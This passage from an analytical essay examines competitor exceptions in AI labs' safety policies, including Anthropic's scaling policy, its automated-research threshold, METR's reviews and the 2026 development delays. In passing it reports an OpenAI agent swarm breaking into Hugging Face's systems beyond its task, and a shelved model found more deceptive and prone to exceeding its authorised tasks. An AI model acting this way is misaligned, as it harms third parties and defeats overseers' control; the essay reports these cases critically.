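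Suppose AI training used to become nine times more effective each year, counting both computing power and better methods. Progress without AI help has since fallen to threefold a year, but AI help keeps the actual rate at ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so double a threefold rate is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Under the April wording, the company could have crossed the threshold. Under the July wording it has not, because it would also need to double the old ninefold rate, to 81-fold a year.

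Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. But the same definition also determines when the company has to consider delaying, and a lab in this example would have no duty to delay even though it depended on AI for most of its progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

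### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic calls Appendix A "Commitments Related to Competitors". The three scenarios in version 3.4 have the same wording as in February. The fourth row of this table adds the case they don't cover.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will have one soon | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
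| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" of the improvement | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
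| **The remaining case.** Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one close competitor is unsafe or impossible to assess | None | Follow its own plans | No |

The remaining case may well be the most common one. Suppose that Anthropic and four rivals are all close to building highly capable models. Three rivals publish excellent evidence of safety and the fourth publishes nothing. Anthropic has no lead and lacks strong evidence about the fourth rival, so Appendix A does not require it to delay, even if that rival is the safest of the five companies.

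Because the duty depends on strong evidence about "all" rivals, it becomes less likely to apply as more companies join the race. If all four rivals were safe, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, it would have evidence about all of them only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With eight safe rivals, the figure would be 17%. If any developer in the world were careless, it would be zero.

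A promise to delay while in the lead is worth having, but it applies when a company gives up the least by delaying. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes full precautions even without a promise. Real companies also have investors and customers to satisfy, so the promise may still restrain Anthropic in that position. But the promise ends as soon as a rival catches up, which is when the model predicts that a leader will start to cut its precautions.

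The scenario in which all close competitors are safe has a different weakness. Anthropic's duty to match its rivals' safeguards would lapse if they all later relaxed those safeguards together, because they would no longer satisfy the scenario's condition. Until then, the standard should be high because the rivals must be able to make strong arguments that catastrophe is unlikely.

The commitment to adopt better safeguards applies more widely than the other two, since it covers all of Anthropic's models and requires only one competitor to do something well. Williams and Freund think it could support a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it. The commitment could work well for new, inexpensive filters or monitoring methods. It won't help with expensive measures, such as security against attacks by states, unless Anthropic could adopt them for no more than the competitor paid.

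### Who has to prove what

Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement. Because the duties begin only when it has clear or strong evidence, a lack of evidence about rivals leaves it free to proceed. Under version 2.2, by contrast, doubt about a model's abilities required the company to add safeguards.

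The standards of evidence differ even within a single scenario. Anthropic has to delay as the leader only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It can stop delaying when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the appendix requires no evidence for that change of mind. A rumour that a rival was catching up might be enough to end the delay.

OpenAI's competitor clause lets it relax its safeguards only if it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless it has evidence. Neither company has to convince an outsider.

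A defender of Anthropic's approach could reply that a secretive developer can exploit a strict evidence rule, as Japan could have done in 1938 by hiding the battleship *Yamato*. Anthropic also hopes its conditions will encourage other companies to invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety, because Anthropic takes on a duty when a rival proves its own systems are safe.

This is a fair argument against requiring proof before a company may respond to a rival, but it doesn't justify letting the company proceed whenever evidence is missing. The naval treaty at least required three months of notice and consultation. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to ask its competitors anything, and may even discourage it from asking, because it could be forced to delay if it found strong evidence that every rival is safe. A better rule would make Anthropic wait for a short, fixed period while an outside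 body looked for evidence about the rivals.

### Disclosure and approval

Anthropic added duties to explain its decisions. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. It must also acknowledge in these reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

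If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

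This is stronger than the footnote. Anthropic now needs the trust's approval, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. Readers of the report can also see the comparison with competitors, which a company using a marginal test would normally keep private. OpenAI considers its rivals' models when judging its safeguards but has no similar duty to publish the comparison.

The policy still has gaps. Anthropic itself decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. The board and the trust approve a periodic report, but the policy does not require their approval before each release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it starts using such a model internally in ways that pose much greater risks, it must publish one within 30 days of recognising this. By the time the board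 and the trust consider a full report, the model may have been in use for months.

Outside reviewers can also criticise Anthropic's decisions but cannot block them, and their review is seldom compulsory. Anthropic must arrange a review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic cannot stop them from disagreeing in public.

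Anthropic also clarified that it might pause development when Appendix A doesn't require it. According to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which had already been true under version 3.0. By version 3.4, the appendix included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. But Anthropic never needed its policy's permission to pause, and a freedom to pause is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

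The seven questions show what Anthropic loosened and what it tightened:

| Question | Emergency clause, 2023 | Footnote, 2024–2025 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Any developer passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posing a serious risk | None needed; no duty to delay arises without a clear lead or proof that all close rivals are safe |
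| Who decides | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Anthropic, probably with board approval as for a policy change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Evidence | A "compelling case" | No standard | No standard for going ahead; clear or strong evidence before a duty to delay begins |
| Notice | Governments, and the public where possible | Public acknowledgement of overall risk | Risk Reports every three to six months, with some updates in between |
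| How much it may relax | "Substantial loosening" | No limit | It may fall short of any industry recommendation |
| Remaining floor | None | None | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, plus reporting duties |
| Return | No date or event | No date or event | When Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all close rivals are safe |

The new policy is better on the last two rows. A company using the footnote could have lowered any safeguard indefinitely. Version 3.4 keeps a set of protections that no competitor's behaviour can reduce, and it describes circumstances in which the stricter duties apply. However, this lower level of protection is now Anthropic's default, whereas previously the company would have had to declare an exception to adopt it.

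### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper had proposed an escape clause for such policies, led the work on version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, he accepted that the biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as needed to keep risks low. His reasons included the great effort it had taken to put ASL-3 into practice and his view that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft, which some people wanted for future models. He also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely, so Anthropic could not expect the government to bind its competitors.

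He argues that a company has a strong reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it into very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's records suggest this was a real problem. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the next threshold for AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the requirement to make a full case that the company had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels.

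Either side could cite those dates. Karnofsky could say the old rule was starting to distort the company's judgement about its own models, and that it is better to report danger candidly than to deny it to keep working. A critic could say Anthropic removed the limit just as it was about to matter. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which suggests it was not simply trying to avoid scrutiny.

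Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency. They prefer the third. They were less worried than others about losing the promise to pause, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it and the footnote already made it conditional.

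Their objection to using the footnote also applies to version 3.4. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is small, so it still has a reason to understate that risk, though it must now publish the comparison. They also leave out a fourth option of keeping the promise but writing a narrower exception, with independent checks and a minimum level of safeguards. That might not have solved the problem of a company being unwilling to declare its own models dangerous, but it would have kept the duty to hold back as the normal rule.

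They don't approve of everything in the rewrite either. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If the core problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also make promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

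The harshest criticism was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken them and that people had relied on them. He also sees a large difference between the old footnote, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards if someone else became dangerous, and the new policy, which lets it reach a dangerous level of capability first unless it has a clear lead or knows that its rivals are safe.

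Mowshowitz's evidence includes past statements by Anthropic employees. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast", like Ulysses resisting the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, which the company could still move. Habryka noted that Karnofsky, by contrast, had consistently described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment.

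The original text gives some support to both sides, but the charge is stronger when it concerns the expectations Anthropic created than when it concerns the policy's literal wording. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, so the rewrite broke no rule. But in 2023 it said it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a level or slightly changing a test, and it promised to arrange its finances for a possible pause. Readers could reasonably conclude that the promise to pause would survive, perhaps with different thresholds. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

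Some people thought Anthropic was right to change course. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how far policy and coordination would advance by 2026, and that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of them. The AI safety researcher known as davidad went further, arguing that racing was now the best choice for most people alive because voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to an international agreement. That claim depends on the same disputed assumptions as other arguments for racing. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed the policy.

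Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that a company that breaks its promises should be held accountable. Walzer takes a similar view of leaders who break a rule for good reasons. In practice, accountability here would mostly mean that governments, employees and competitors give less weight to Anthropic's next promise, which would hurt Anthropic because it wants its rivals to coordinate with it.

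Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to treat its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead whenever stopping would hurt the company. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period despite significant harm to itself. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company decided in November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models. This could become such a case if the pause lasts.

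## What companies did and offered in 2026

No AI company is known to have used a competitor exception in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic instead held back training runs and finished models, and their leaders offered to slow down further if rivals or governments joined them. Anthropic's pause on releases was one of several such decisions that autumn. The hardest to interpret came three weeks after Anthropic announced it had met the threshold for its strictest rules.

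### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. OpenAI then paused some of its training. It had good reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did, because more training might have produced more capable agents with the same fault. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

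OpenAI's decision in September to shelve a model is better evidence. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but dropped the plan, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

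OpenAI found these faults in its own tests and acted before customers encountered them. But an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to act. The wait was also short, since OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Neither decision tested OpenAI's competitor clause, which matters only when a careless rival has already built something comparable.

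### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described three separate delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which some news reports conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his account of the first two. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

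The release pause looks like an if-then commitment doing its job, since the models had become more capable and the matching safeguards weren't ready. The third delay went further, because it concerned a model that did not exist yet. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.)

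*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives the reasons for the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. It wanted the time mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pause, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

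Anthropic also reassigned staff. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had gone to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reprints a TechCrunch report, lists their tasks as fixing security flaws, setting up highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning the training data and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own. These moves may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, because a training run can start late and still finish, but the people who would have improved it are now doing other work.

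Smaller-scale research continued throughout. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this research would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, where he works on forecasting AI progress, that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this model-based estimate is slightly too low.

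Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is counting the time Anthropic may lose against its rivals and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. That date depends heavily on research that never stopped. So the delay may set Anthropic back quite a lot and bring everyone else very little benefit, apart from whatever the company does to make the model safer.

### The 14-day wait

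Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei proposed that legislation start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

Suppose a developer needs 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days, 16% longer, and a 60-day wait stretches it to 150 days, 67% longer. If AI help later cuts the building time to 30 days, the 14-day wait adds 47% and the 60-day wait triples the cycle. A fixed wait therefore lengthens the cycle by a larger percentage as research speeds up, which is when a limit is most useful. These figures are upper bounds, since researchers can keep using the older model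 during the wait.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. He generously assumes that the legal wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised to start its own wait but has called it an experiment, so it has not committed to continuing it.

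### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

In Anthropic's policy, the remaining promises to delay apply to models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. In November the company decided it had met this threshold, which makes the decision the best available test of whether those promises constrain the company.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced the decision through the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It dropped a sentence stating that it had not designated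 any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on the model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release, is dated one day earlier. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible because a model can meet the policy's threshold under either of two tests. One is whether the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, and the company thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to that. The November finding used the other test, a doubling of progress, which Anthropic need only "observe or expect".

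Counting a company's expectations of faster progress is sensible. By the time a new model's test scores show the acceleration, the research that produced the model is over, so a company that waits for the scores will act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it.

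### Whether the duty to delay applied

Under the "in the lead" scenario in Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic must delay if it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Meeting the threshold on 10 November did not establish whether either condition held.

The duty applies to a model, but a doubled rate of progress is measured across a company, so Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.2 was not highly capable and that the models it expected were not imminent. The opposite reading is more natural, because Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its coming models and so presumably expected one of them to cross it before long. Without a date, nobody outside the company can tell.

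The second condition is harder to meet. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a rival might well have a comparable model "soon". In September he had also described AI-driven acceleration as starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic has published no evidence that it has a clear lead.

So the duty to delay probably did not apply, though Anthropic has never publicly confirmed this. Its filing said that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, and Amodei presented the delay among actions that were "voluntary and unilateral". The accounts by Nolan, Johnson and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, do not connect the delay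 to Appendix A.

Anthropic therefore appears to have done more than its policy required. This is to the company's credit, but it reflects badly on the policy, because Anthropic passed the threshold for the strictest rules without clearly being obliged to wait for anything. Whether the delay counts as voluntary or required also affects how it can end. Anthropic can end a voluntary delay once it is satisfied, but under the "in the lead" duty it would need a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, unless it stopped believing that it had a significant lead.

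### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated R&D threshold, almost four months before Anthropic announced the crossing.

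*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's private report with the more reassuring public version. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

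METR's wider investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews with researchers, though METR did not ask to try the models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out "well-specified", which matters because nobody knows how far such gains carry over to open-ended work.

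The speed-up figure is very rough, and METR would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimates were also rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more.

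A doubled pace would not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because the policy compares progress with what the company would expect without much help from AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, making the actual pace only 1.67 times as fast. If the pace had tripled, the pace without AI would have been 1.4, and the ratio would be 2.14. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having met the threshold or not having met it. METR also warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger than it was. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to compare its progress with its fastest earlier rate as well.

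Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, and better methods depend on more than researchers' labour. She roughly estimates that AI would need to make researchers about ten times as productive to sustain a doubling of overall progress. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

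Readers can't resolve the disagreement because they can't see the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the November finding rested on that kind of forecast. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

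This is a competitor exception applied to disclosure. It has some merit, since publishing working methods for automating AI research could make the race worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But the need to keep details from rivals doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy, or publishing a summary that sounds more certain than the private one.

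### Offers that depended on others

Employees made the first large offer to slow down together. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

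None of them promised to slow down. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to do this together before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

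The signatories chose the word "pace" carefully. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth's reading that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not strapping a giant rocket engine to the car. Many signatories wanted better medicine and science soon and feared only a sudden leap. In the two-developer model, they look like players who would rather hold back if the other side does too. That would make the race a problem of trust, which verification could help solve. But they spoke as employees, and most of them do not decide what their companies do.

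In September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was persuaded because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He argued that current models would give developers something to study in the time they gained.

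His November essay added an outline for legislation. Taken together, the proposals depend on others to very different degrees:

| Proposal | Who else has to act | What Anthropic did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Nobody, though Amodei wants governments to require it of every frontier company | Brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits | Congress, and agencies or licensed testers | Publishes its own Risk Reports |
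| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Congress and an agency | Began a 14-day trial |
| Power to block training or deployment without matching safeguards | Congress and an agency | Delayed its next pretraining run, a release and wider internal use |
| Common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies | Rivals, with government support for coordination that is legally difficult | Nothing binding |
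| Coordination with China | The US and Chinese governments, and some way to verify compliance | Nothing it could do alone |

The steps that would slow the whole field are in the lower rows of the table, where Anthropic has offered a small sample or can do nothing by itself, as its policy would lead one to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's October filing to mean that it would not pace the frontier alone, beyond admitting evaluators, and that its business would lose to its rivals unless it automated AI research. A month later, Anthropic delayed pretraining on its own. The delay was small, but the company had not prepared its investors for it.

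### How rivals and the law responded

OpenAI partly matched the first step. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced in mid-November that four outside groups would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. Amodei would count this as a success for his "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies soon take more interest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had also recommended steps like this across the industry, so the pressure didn't come only from Anthropic.

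Competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown because it forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

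Public statements of opinion seem weak grounds for alleging a conspiracy, but the suit may discourage companies from making the most useful kind of promise, which is to wait if their competitors also wait. That sounds much more like an agreement between competitors than a promise to wait regardless. Companies that fear being sued therefore have a reason to prefer unilateral delays, which they can end whenever they like, to mutual ones that would bind them. Most of the specialists whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

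### Objections to pacing

Amodei considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

His own figures complicate the first reason. In September he hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, a delay that long would use up the whole lead and possibly more. He proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to widen the lead, and seeking an agreement with China. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't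 slow development in either country.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

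Even Lifland's much stricter plan contains a competitor exception. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it starts with a pause and allows racing only as a last resort, much like METR's version of the escape clause. The plan's weakness is that China might see a pause meant as a signal only as a chance to catch up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the offers. Amodei admits that leading helps Anthropic pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that its standard for adequate safety is still far too low to justify this. He also notes that Amodei concedes the method works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has given up so far and still set an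 example.

### Restraint, or a delay a leader can afford

Anthropic's conduct can be read generously, as giving up time and staff in a close race when no rule or accident forced it to, or suspiciously, as choosing a delay that would do it little harm. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably produce a whistleblower. Evaluators with employee-like access should also make a pause harder to fake.

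The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, while former allies were attacking the company. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors clearly did not panic, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of what a delay costs, especially amid rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in codebreaking.

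Anthropic's rivals may also have been unable to exploit the gap. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He also thought that Chinese companies were falling behind because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If he is right, Anthropic lost little ground, and even the purely selfish leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model would have taken more care.

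Both readings are probably partly true. The staff transfers are hard to explain as mere show, while the continued research and the 14-day wait look like restraint limited to what Anthropic's lead allowed. Suppose an observer initially thought Anthropic was equally likely to be a company that would hold back even if doing so harmed it seriously, or one that would hold back only if the harm was small. If the first kind of company would announce such a delay 90% of the time and the second kind 60% of the time, the announcement should raise the observer's confidence that Anthropic is the first kind from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but either kind of company could easily have made the same announcement.

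The delay does not yet meet Mowshowitz's test either, which was an extended pause despite significant harm to the company. Competitor exceptions are meant for situations where a careless rival has overtaken the company that holds back, and no careless rival was known to have done so during any of the 2026 delays.

No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the first days of December. OpenAI had published its own call for common rules on the same day as Amodei's essay. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in encryption. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency wanted them to pause that research, but they announced no pause. Still, two close competitors had publicly described the same restraint, though on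 a narrow subject and under pressure from a government agency.

If Anthropic starts pretraining in January as scheduled, it could publish the security and alignment standard it was waiting to meet and let its embedded evaluators confirm that the company had met it. If it does neither, outsiders won't know whether it ended the delay because its safeguards were ready or because a rival was getting close.

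## Exceptions in law and in government commitments

Anthropic presented its 2026 delays as voluntary, but some of AI companies' safety promises are now legal duties. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover the most capable models. To some extent, these laws narrow the exceptions that companies write for themselves, leave others unchanged, and add new ones.

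### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

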